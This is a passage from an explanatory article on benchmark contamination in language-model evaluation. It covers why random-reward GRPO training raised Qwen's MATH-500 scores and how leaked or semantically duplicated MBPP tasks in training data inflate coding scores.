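*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the completion test on several models. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but more weakly, and Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no sign of memorisation. However, Anand's search found long passages from 77 MATH-500 questions in OLMo 2's training corpus, so a model can evidently train on a question without being able to recite it later.

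Fine-tuning can also hide a leak. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by a larger model. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest for only 2.6 percent of problems in Anand's test, compared with 54.6 percent for the base model in the original audit. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from what the base model learned, although Anand notes that his results do not prove this. A check for whether a fine-tuned model has seen MATH-500 should therefore include its base model.

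Anand's November 2026 audit tested seven models, all released before February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a completion test on MATH-500 for a model released since February. Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, was one of the newest models he tested, and it completed 2.2 percent of the questions. Its developers removed matches with MATH from the later stages of training but not from pretraining, so Olmo 3 may have seen the questions despite its low completion rate.

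## Why did training on random rewards raise MATH-500 scores?

In 2025, researchers found that a Qwen model's MATH-500 score rose by about 20 points after reinforcement learning in which coin flips decided the rewards. A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from the rewards. Several groups have since offered explanations, but they disagree about what changed in the model and how random rewards could have changed it.

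### The experiment

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 or 0. Only the rule for assigning rewards differed between runs.

| An answer receives a reward of 1 if... | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
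|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| it matches that most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it has something inside `\boxed{}` | 13.8 |

Training with coin-flip rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score from 49.4 percent to about 71 percent, while rewarding correct answers raised it to about 78 percent. Coin-flip rewards and rewards for wrong answers are called spurious because they are unrelated or opposed to correctness.

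The probability of a reward made little difference. Randomly rewarding each answer with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, fewer than 2 percent of problems have a rewarded answer among their 16 answers. The other problems have no effect on the model because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same problem.

The same training did much less for other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with rewards that carried some information about the right answer. Spurious rewards mostly left these models' scores unchanged or lowered them.

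The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model's release, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Why random rewards should do nothing

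GRPO turns each reward r into an "advantage", which determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely:

A = (r − mean reward of the 16 answers) / (their standard deviation)

If eight answers receive a reward of 1 and eight receive 0, the first eight have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. When coin flips decide the rewards, a correct answer is as likely to get +1 as −1, so its advantage averages zero.

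If most of the model's answers are correct, most of the answers that are randomly rewarded will be correct, but so will most of those that are penalised. Shao and colleagues point out that these two effects cancel, so the high share of correct answers doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Chance alone could raise a model's score in one run and lower it in another. A consistent rise requires something in the algorithm that pushes the model in one direction even when rewards are random. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping, a standard safeguard in GRPO, has this effect.

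### The clipping argument

GRPO updates the model several times on the same batch of answers. To stop it from moving too far, the algorithm tracks how much the probability of each token has changed since the model wrote the answer:

ratio = p_new / p_old

With a clip of 0.2, the limits on the ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. If an answer has a positive advantage, training raises the probability of each of its tokens until that token's ratio exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, training lowers each token's probability until its ratio falls below 0.8.

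Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. These pushes cancel on average while the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the average push is down. Below 0.8, it removes the downward pushes, so the average push is up.

A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 (0.85 × 0.8) and 1.02 (0.85 × 1.2). No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit, and clipping never produces a net push down. Clipping can still produce a net push up if the probability falls below the lower limit. The same is true of any token that starts above 0.833 (1 ÷ 1.2).

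A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability can cross either one. Clipping pushes the probability back down after a large rise and back up after a large fall, so Wu and colleagues expect it to stay roughly the same. Over many updates, the asymmetry would favour whatever the model was already very likely to write.

Random rewards still push the token with probability 0.85 down about half the time. Clipping adds a net upward push only after the token's probability has fallen below 0.68, which should be rare.

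Experiments on clipping have produced conflicting results. When Shao and colleagues removed it, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs reached high scores by chance. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Their runs without clipping often improved, while clipping could make the score decline.

Chen and colleagues also found that the model never reached the upper limit on more than 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping cannot supply a useful signal. This calculation is weaker evidence than their training runs, because the larger part averages zero when rewards are random, and a small effect in a consistent direction can outweigh larger ones that cancel out.

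Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with other algorithms. With random rewards, performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, as theory predicts, but GRPO and the older PPO, which also uses clipping, could raise or lower it considerably. Even on a toy problem without a language model, in which an algorithm learns to choose among several options, GRPO increasingly chose those that had been more likely at the start. GRPO therefore seems to reinforce behaviour that was already likely, whether or not clipping is the reason.

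Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs) fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy cannot be the general explanation for the gains.

Lower entropy may still help when a model's most likely answers are mostly right, because concentrating on them raises its score. The model becomes more consistently wrong if those answers are mostly wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIMEs, its score fluctuated with little improvement.

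### More reasoning in code

If GRPO strengthens habits a model already has, one of those habits must have helped Qwen's score. Shao and colleagues identified a candidate, writing Python code in answers, which they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers before training and in more than 90 percent after training on spurious rewards.

The model could not run this code. It wrote a program and then predicted the output. For one MATH-500 problem, on the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places, and concluded that the answer was 3√13.

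Before training, the model got 60.9 percent of its answers with code right and 28.0 percent of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 percent for the second figure, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have produced a score of

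0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5 percent.

That is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half the actual gain. The estimate is crude because the problems the model first solved in plain language may differ in difficulty from the others.

Shao and colleagues also divided the gain by problem, averaging over several kinds of reward. Problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58.3 percent of the gain. Another 21.4 percent came from problems that it answered in plain language both before and after training, so code cannot explain that part.

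A correlation between code and accuracy doesn't prove that code helps, so researchers also tested the effect of prompting models to use code. Without any training, they made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 percent, which suggests why strengthening existing habits would help one model and not another.

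They then tried to prevent the habit by withholding the reward from any answer that contained the word "python". Rewarding boxed answers then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Code reasoning therefore cannot be the only way to raise the score. Another is to repeat less text, since rewarding answers only for avoiding repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

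Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, used code in 92.2 percent of its answers, and those answers were less accurate than the rest. Nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it switched from code to plain language.

Shao and colleagues have changed the paper's emphasis since 2025. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the main explanation and code reasoning as a case study of what clipping can amplify. They also state that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

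### Recalling leaked answers

Wu and colleagues argue instead that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve leaked answers. Their audit had shown that the model could complete many MATH-500 questions from their opening words. In their version of the clipping argument, the leaked answers already had a high probability but the required answer format did not, so the model produced the remembered answers once training had taught it the format.

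If they are right, random rewards should not help on problems that the model has never seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps. One five-step example is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

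which equals about 8586.000365.

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 for an exact match would almost never occur. Wu and colleagues instead used a graded reward for the "correct" condition. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, it is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns nearly the full reward, and 8587 earns about half.

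They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on another 300, then repeated the experiment with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average score eventually exceeded the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, it made small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and the gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding errors and penalising correct answers quickly ruined its performance.

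These results fit the memory explanation, and Wu and colleagues conclude that they rule out the alternative, that Qwen gains from random rewards because it is good at mathematics. That conclusion is too strong, because being unseen is not the only way RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500. A competition problem requires a model to choose a method, and the calculation afterwards is often short. RandomCalculation states the whole calculation and requires many digits of precision. Writing Python is unlikely to help much if the model still has to work out the long decimals without running the code.

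Wu and colleagues report that tokens in the ten-step problems typically had a probability of about 0.5, where their clipping argument predicts no effect. But the model could have been more confident on MATH-500 either because it remembered the answers or because the problems were easier for it. Unseen competition problems as difficult as those in MATH-500 would be a better test, since the model would still have to choose a method but could not remember the answers.

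Wu and colleagues also compared the model's outputs before and after training, using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. After training on random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 for MATH-500 and about 0.25 for RandomCalculation. They interpret the high similarity on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. Another explanation could be that the model solves familiar kinds of problem in much the same way each time, whereas long calculations give it many chances to diverge.

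### What changed inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for signs of recall in the model's internal workings. They first compared the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with that of a version trained on spurious rewards. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well. As training on incorrect rewards continued, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues infer that Qwen had developed a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

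Yan and colleagues then tried to locate the shortcut. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they copied the trained model's internal activity at a given layer into the same layer of the original model. This recovered many of the correct answers up to layer 20, but far fewer from layer 21 on. They believe that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that the later layers adapt to this signal.

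They also restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 questions that they classed as leaked fell from 98 to 86 percent. Accuracy barely changed on the other questions or on LiveMathBench, the newer test that the model cannot complete from memory. Strengthening or weakening ten selected neurons in layer 18 moved the score on leaked datasets by about four points in either direction.

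The paper's weak point is how it identified leaked questions. It counted a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. That definition would also include questions the model newly solved by writing code or by putting its answer in a box. The original model also scores 78 percent on the leaked MATH-500 questions in the restoration test, although by definition it should have got them wrong. Perhaps the test used different settings, but the labels do not seem very stable.

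A later check in the same paper gives a better idea of how many answers depend on the shortcut. Yan and colleagues built a detector that flags questions with signs of leakage at layer 19, and they weakened the suspect neurons only for those questions. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, the detector flagged 79. With the neurons weakened, the model failed 19 of these, so its new success on 15 percent of the 128 depended on those neurons. The other 109 answers stayed correct, but some may still rely on memory, because the detector was set cautiously and the neurons were only partly suppressed.

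Yan and colleagues accept that spurious rewards can also improve something other than memory. On LiveMathBench, these rewards produced a small gain, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the expected format or had begun to use abilities it already had.

### Can contamination explain all of it?

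Chen and colleagues argue that it cannot. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had already been fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek's larger R1, and its MATH-500 score rose about as much under random rewards as Qwen's did. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, did not show a similar gain. (Shao and colleagues did see it improve, but more slowly than the larger model.)

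The comparison shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen and that contamination may not be enough to produce it. It does not show that the effect occurs without contamination. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model fine-tuned on outputs from R1, and Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama model and R1.

Their alternative is that stronger models benefit more. Suppose n of a model's 16 answers are correct. With correct rewards, those n answers together receive

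n × (16 − n) / 16

more reward than they would if each got the group average. This is the useful signal, and it comes to 4 when 8 answers are correct, 3 when 12 are and 0.94 when 15 are. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of it random rewards destroy on average. Above the halfway point, this "damage" gets smaller as the model gets better, which they take as the reason that strong models can gain.

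But the expected damage equals the useful signal in every case. A strong model loses less because it had less signal to begin with, and random rewards still leave it with no useful signal on average. The calculation also shows that the random variation is smaller for strong models, which may explain why their scores are steadier under random rewards but not why they go up.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) raises another difficulty for this account. The study trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One gained more than the other on average, although both had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident. The difference must therefore come from the checkpoints themselves, presumably from what each had learned earlier. *Mirage or Method?* likewise identifies a model's success on the task before reinforcement learning, when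 given several attempts, as a key factor in whether such surprising results appear.

### What a fine-tuner can infer from a gain on Qwen

Most of these explanations are compatible, because some concern how random rewards change a model and others concern which change raises the score. Clipping, or another bias in GRPO, could strengthen both code reasoning and the recall of leaked answers. Code reasoning and recall may also overlap. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of Qwen's answers to incomplete MATH-500 questions, so the training data may have contained leaked problems with solutions written in code.

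The disagreement over clipping is harder to resolve, because Shao and colleagues found that the gain depended on clipping and Chen and colleagues found that it did not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. According to the review, the studies do agree that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

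Suppose a new RLVR method raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49 to 71 percent. Rewards assigned by coin flip produced the same gain, so this result would not be evidence that the new reward taught the model any mathematics. Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that understated what the base model could do, a problem Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suspect in several RLVR papers.

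A more informative comparison is with a second run that is identical except that its rewards are random. *Spurious Rewards* recommends this control, along with tests on other model families. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than random ones did. This difference is evidence that correct rewards had an additional effect, but it does not measure how much mathematics the model learned from them. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language, so the two runs reached their scores in different ways.

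A gain from random rewards can still be useful if the model has started to use a method that suits it, because it may also do better on new problems of the same kind. However, a one-line prompt about Python achieved 15 of the 21 points without any training. If the model has only become better at retrieving leaked answers, the gain is no use outside the benchmark. Either change can raise a MATH-500 score, so the score alone is not enough to tell which one occurred.

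These findings apply most directly to GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math base models, which date from 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, improved little with any reward, including the correct one. The clipping argument does not apply to SFT, which does not use this kind of clipping. But SFT can still change a model's answer format or its use of code, so a fine-tuner who sees a MATH-500 gain after SFT on a Qwen base model has the same reason to check what caused it.

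## Has MBPP leaked, and do the extra tests in MBPP+ help?

MBPP has leaked widely, and the extra tests in MBPP+ do little to correct for this. They are meant to catch wrong programs that pass the three original tests. MBPP+ keeps MBPP's tasks, so a model that has trained on a task and its solution has an advantage on both versions. If it recalls a correct program, that program will pass the extra tests too.

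The extra tests could even increase this advantage on ambiguous tasks. In Task 594, for example, the description leaves unclear whether the difference should be signed, but a model that has memorised the reference solution can reproduce the signed version that the tests require. The extra tests do help against one narrow kind of leak. A model that has memorised only the expected outputs of the original tests could write a program that just returns those outputs, and this program would fail on new inputs.

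MBPP+ includes tasks from MBPP's official training set, so anyone who fine-tunes on that set and then reports an MBPP+ score has trained on part of the test. MBPP is divided into test, training, validation and few-shot prompt sets, and MBPP+ draws on the cleaned-up subset of 427 tasks, which mixes all four. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 257 of the 427 belong to the test set. MBPP+ has 378 tasks, so at least 121 come from outside the test set. The validation and few-shot sets hold only 100 tasks between them, so at least 21 must come from the training set.

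### Early searches for MBPP's solutions and questions

The first detailed search for MBPP in training data looked for its solutions. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched the GitHub portion of the Pile and the Python files of the Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code. For each of the 500 test tasks, they compared the reference solution with every passage of the same length and kept the 500 most similar programs. They then ran these through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names and spacing. They counted a task as seen if either comparison gave a perfect match.

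By this measure, the Pile contained solutions to 3.6 percent of the tasks (18) and the Stack to 20.8 percent (104), even though the Stack's developers had already removed text that matched MBPP.

StarCoderBase-15.5B, trained on the Stack, passed 71.2 percent of the 104 seen tasks and 33.8 percent of the rest. To check whether the seen tasks were easier, Riddell and colleagues also looked at CodeGen-NL-16B, trained on the Pile, which contains solutions to only two of the 104. It passed 11.5 percent of them, compared with 19.6 percent of all 500 tasks, so for this model they were harder than average. If StarCoderBase would otherwise have done no better on the seen tasks than on the rest, the leak added about eight points to its overall score of 41.6 percent.

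Some of the matches are false, however. One MBPP task is to count the positive numbers in a list. Dolos gave a perfect score to a program in the Stack that counts the numbers that are zero or negative, because it differs from the task's solution only in the direction of one comparison. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge such false positives and also that their search misses correct solutions written in another way.

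Seeing a matching solution in training may not help a model much if the question doesn't appear with it. One MBPP task asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. Similar programs appear at least ten times in the Stack, yet StarCoderBase failed the task. Such a short program probably appears in many contexts that have no connection to MBPP's description of the task.

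Dai and colleagues instead entered each MBPP question in the Bing search engine and counted it as contaminated if a web page contained text with a similarity score above 0.7 out of 1. By this measure, 65.4 percent of the test set was contaminated in 2024. This shows that the questions were on the web, but it doesn't show that any particular model had trained on them.

Dai and colleagues found many of the tasks on tutorial sites such as GeeksforGeeks. They suggest this is because MBPP's crowd workers could consult the internet while writing tasks, and nobody filtered out questions taken directly from websites. If so, some of the "leaked" text is older than the benchmark, and developers who remove every copy of MBPP from their training data would still keep the tutorials that some of its tasks came from.

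### Three routes from a benchmark to a model

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a coding benchmark can influence a model: direct copies in the training data, synthetic data that resembles the benchmark, and the choice of checkpoints by benchmark score. Choosing checkpoints this way can cause overfitting even if no test item enters the training data.

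Direct copies are common because coding benchmarks are small and easy to republish. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the prompts of HumanEval, another coding benchmark, and found every prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the results were copies of the whole dataset. They also note that when outsiders evaluate a commercial model, they send the benchmark's questions to the company that runs it. If the company later trains on a sample of its users' requests, that sample may include some of the questions, perhaps reworded or reformatted.

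Evol-instruct is a popular synthetic dataset of about 110,000 programming tasks with solutions, which language models wrote for other models to learn from. Some of its tasks closely resemble MBPP's. Matton and colleagues added it to the fine-tuning data of Command R Refresh, a model from their company, Cohere. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9 percent and its MBPP score by 2 percent. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new tasks they wrote for the paper, did not change.

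This pattern would fit leakage, but it is weak evidence that MBPP leaked. The increase is small, and LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems) is harder because its writers had to write tasks that a strong model could not solve. A model that had become slightly better at basic programming might therefore not improve on LBPP.

Matton and colleagues also raise the possibility that nothing leaked. The number of short, self-contained programming tasks like those asked in interviews is limited, so a synthetic set of 100,000 examples may cover most of them, including most of MBPP, even if its makers never used the benchmark.

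### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how complete this coverage is in Olmo 3's public training data. They searched for semantic duplicates in all of its post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

To find them, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The similarity of two texts with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

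cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For every MBPP task, they took the 0.1 percent of texts with the highest similarity in each of five datasets. They gave 100 of these texts per dataset to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which decided whether each one was a semantic duplicate. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

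Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 closest texts per dataset. When the 100 texts were instead sampled at random from the closest 0.1 percent, 99.6 percent of tasks had one. For CodeForces, a benchmark of much harder competition problems, the share was 75.9 percent.

The 100 percent result is less striking because each task was compared with 500 texts, any of which could count as a duplicate. In a comparison with human labels, the AI judge wrongly labeled 5 percent of unrelated pairs as duplicates. At that rate, 500 unrelated texts would produce about 25 false duplicates per task before the second check. But for about 90 percent of the tasks, the closest match alone was enough to find a duplicate, which occasional errors cannot explain. The judge also missed 16.5 percent of cases where the training item was a more general version of the task.

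Very few of the duplicates are copies. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,200 of them by type:

| Relation of the training item to the MBPP task | Share of duplicates (%) |
|---|---|
| Different problem, same algorithm | 42.9 |
| More general problem | 22.6 |
| Same problem in other words | 19.3 |
| Same problem in another programming language | 7.9 |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 4.1 |
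| Nearly word for word | 2.2 |
| Same problem in another human language | 1.0 |

One MBPP task is to check whether two lists have at least one element in common. Its duplicate is to list all the common elements. A model that can produce this list only has to check whether it is empty to solve the first task.

The connection is less direct for a task that asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but recognizing this is arguably the hardest part of the first task.

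Some of the published examples would fail MBPP's tests if a model copied their method exactly. The duplicate for "find the volume of a sphere" is a function in C or a related language that computes 4/3 with integer division. This gives 1, so the volume is a quarter too low. The duplicate for "sort a dictionary by value" puts the smallest value first, whereas the reference solution puts the largest first. A model could still learn something useful from either example, but "semantic duplicate" does not always mean that the answer has leaked.

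Spiesberger and colleagues also estimate how common duplicates are. About 40 percent of the sampled texts in the top 0.1 percent were duplicates, which gives

0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004,

or 4 training examples in 10,000 for an average MBPP task. This number should be treated with caution. Multiplied by MBPP+'s 378 tasks, it would come to 15 percent of the training data, most of which has nothing to do with Python exercises. Either the same example often counts as a duplicate of several tasks, or the estimate is too high.

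### Why estimates run from about 1 to 100 percent

The published contamination rates for MBPP differ so much because each study counts something different.

| Source | What had to match | Where | Share of tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram mini's monitor | The question, word for word | Eight text corpora | 1.8 at most |
| Riddell and colleagues | The reference solution, in text or structure | GitHub part of the Pile | 3.6 |
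| Riddell and colleagues | The same | Python files of the Stack | 20.8 |
| Dai and colleagues | The question, approximately | The web, through Bing | 65.4 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | The task, or one that teaches how to solve it | Olmo 3's training data | 100 |

The rate tends to rise as the definition of a match becomes broader, but it also depends on the source, since the same method found almost six times as many solutions in the Stack as in the Pile. The top of the table is more relevant to whether a model has seen MBPP's exact wording, and the bottom row to whether any MBPP tasks are new to the model. Probably almost none are new to Olmo 3.

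All these figures count tasks with at least one match. They do not show how often each task appeared in a model's training data or how much the model's score rose as a result.

### Why standard filters miss the duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published decontamination methods to the semantic duplicates they had found and measured how many each one would have removed.

| Method | MBPP duplicates removed (%) |
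|---|---|
| Matching 50-character strings (GPT-4) | 0.27 |
| Comparison of code structure and tokens | 0.21 |
| Similarity of code embeddings, threshold 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Matching 13-word sequences (GPT-3) | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.04 |
| All methods combined | 0.57 |

As with MATH-500, short questions are a problem for string matching, and MBPP's questions average only 15.7 words, according to Dai and colleagues. One task reads "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure". Its duplicate in Olmo 3's data, a function with a comment about "a list that may contain other lists", has the same purpose but hardly any of the same wording.

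The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters because Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data, which may have removed the duplicates that an ordinary filter can catch. On raw data, these methods might therefore remove a larger share of MBPP contamination than 0.57 percent. The result does show that data can pass every one of these filters and still contain a semantic duplicate of every task.

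Even a filter that compares meanings, like the code-embedding filter, can miss duplicates if its threshold is too strict. In the search of Olmo 3's data, which used a different embedding model, 60 to 85 percent of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, but few pairs were that similar. The share of duplicates rose most steeply between similarities of 0.4 and 0.7. A lower threshold would catch more duplicates but also remove a lot of unrelated code.

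Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend a classifier that reads both texts, and they trained one for MBPP. On pairs not used in training, it found 89.3 percent of the duplicates, and 97.7 percent of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. The AI judge supplied the labels for this test, so these numbers measure agreement with the judge more than with human readers.

Filters can also miss exact copies. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word, although the developers reported the model's score on it. They have since corrected the error.

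### What training on duplicates does to the score

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues divided MBPP into two halves of about 210 tasks each. They fine-tuned three versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct and tested them on the original tasks from both halves. The first version trained on exact copies of the tasks in one half. The second trained on semantic duplicates of those tasks, for which Claude Opus 4.5 had paraphrased the questions and written alternative solutions that passed the tests. The third trained on texts from Olmo 3's own data that were similar to MBPP tasks but were not duplicates. HumanEval served as the control benchmark.

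| Training data | Trained half (%) | Other half (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on exact copies raised the score on the trained half by 16.6 points and barely changed it on the other half, as one would expect from memorisation. A fine-tuner who looked only at the trained half would have mistaken the gain for a large improvement in programming. The apparent fall on HumanEval could be chance.

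Semantic duplicates had a different effect, raising scores by 8.7 points on the trained half, 7.2 on the other half and 11.7 on HumanEval. The model therefore also improved on tasks whose duplicates it had not trained on, including tasks from another benchmark.

The results for semantic duplicates are less certain than those for exact copies. Each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3 to 4 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two MBPP scores has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The gain on the untrained half is 1.5 times that standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. The gain on HumanEval is about twice its standard error, and the gain from exact copies on the trained half is 3.5 times its standard error.

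The paper's title refers to "shallow generalization", where a model improves on a benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks. The best example is MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries. Training on duplicates of half of the mysteries raised the score on both halves from 66 percent to between 86 and 88, but the score on a second detective benchmark stayed the same. That second benchmark is a poor control, though, because Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on it and random guessing would score about 24. MBPP is an exception, because training on its semantic duplicates also improved scores on HumanEval.

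Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic rate of duplication, 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples. They took this rate from MBPP but applied it to MuSR, because Olmo 3's training data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR that could affect the result. They fine-tuned three base models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries.

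The duplicates of each mystery were a small share of the training data, but together they made up 5 percent of it. A model that sees so many murder mysteries may improve simply because it has practised that type of task. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 also arose because the model without duplicates got worse, with its score on the same mysteries falling from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment shows that a modest amount of soft contamination can raise a benchmark score by ten points, but not that it has done so for MBPP.

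### Is a duplicate of "flatten a list" leakage or ordinary learning?

Flattening a nested list, which turns [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3], is a standard exercise, and any large collection of Python code will contain many functions that do it. Nobody would accuse human programmers of cheating if they passed this task because they had learned it in a course. It would make little sense to remove all such functions from the training data, because a model that had never seen one would be a worse programming assistant.

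The argument for calling it leakage is that developers report a score on 378 tasks to estimate performance on tasks outside the benchmark. This works only if the training data cover the 378 about as well as they cover other tasks. If the data cover every MBPP task but only some of the tasks that users will bring, the score overestimates how well the model will do for those users.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may not need their models to handle unfamiliar tasks if they can include all common tasks in the training data. They reply that developers should then say so, and that even very good coverage may not be the same as the ability to solve new problems.

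Which view is right depends on what the score is meant to show. MBPP+ remains a reasonable test of whether a model can write common short functions, and for that purpose it matters little where the model learned them. The coverage becomes a problem when someone uses the score to show that a model has improved at programming in general. It also matters when comparing training sets, because a set with many MBPP-like exercises may produce a higher score than one with more varied code, even if the more varied set makes the model more useful.

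Transfer to other tasks can help distinguish leakage from learning. By that standard, training on exact copies was leakage, because the gain did not extend even to the other half of MBPP. Training on semantic duplicates looks more like learning, because Olmo 3 also improved on HumanEval, but the experiment does not show that the duplication caused the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model than Olmo 3 and was told to vary its methods and explain each line of code in a comment. Olmo 3 may have improved because it was trained on good, well-explained programs, regardless of which tasks they solved. The version trained on similar texts cannot rule this out, since those texts were not new solutions by Claude. A better control would have been to train on the same number of Claude's solutions to tasks unrelated to MBPP.

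Olmo 3's training data already contained duplicates of the MBPP tasks, including those in the "other half". Fine-tuning on the first half may therefore have made it easier for the model to use what it had learned about the second.

### Contamination that returns after fine-tuning

A leak can have no visible effect on a base model's score and still raise the score of a model fine-tuned from it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, showed this by contaminating models on purpose. They started from four small base models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Google's Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on another 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They trained a second copy of each model on the same data plus five copies of the MBPP test set and five of the GSM8K test set, scattered through the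 first 2 billion tokens.

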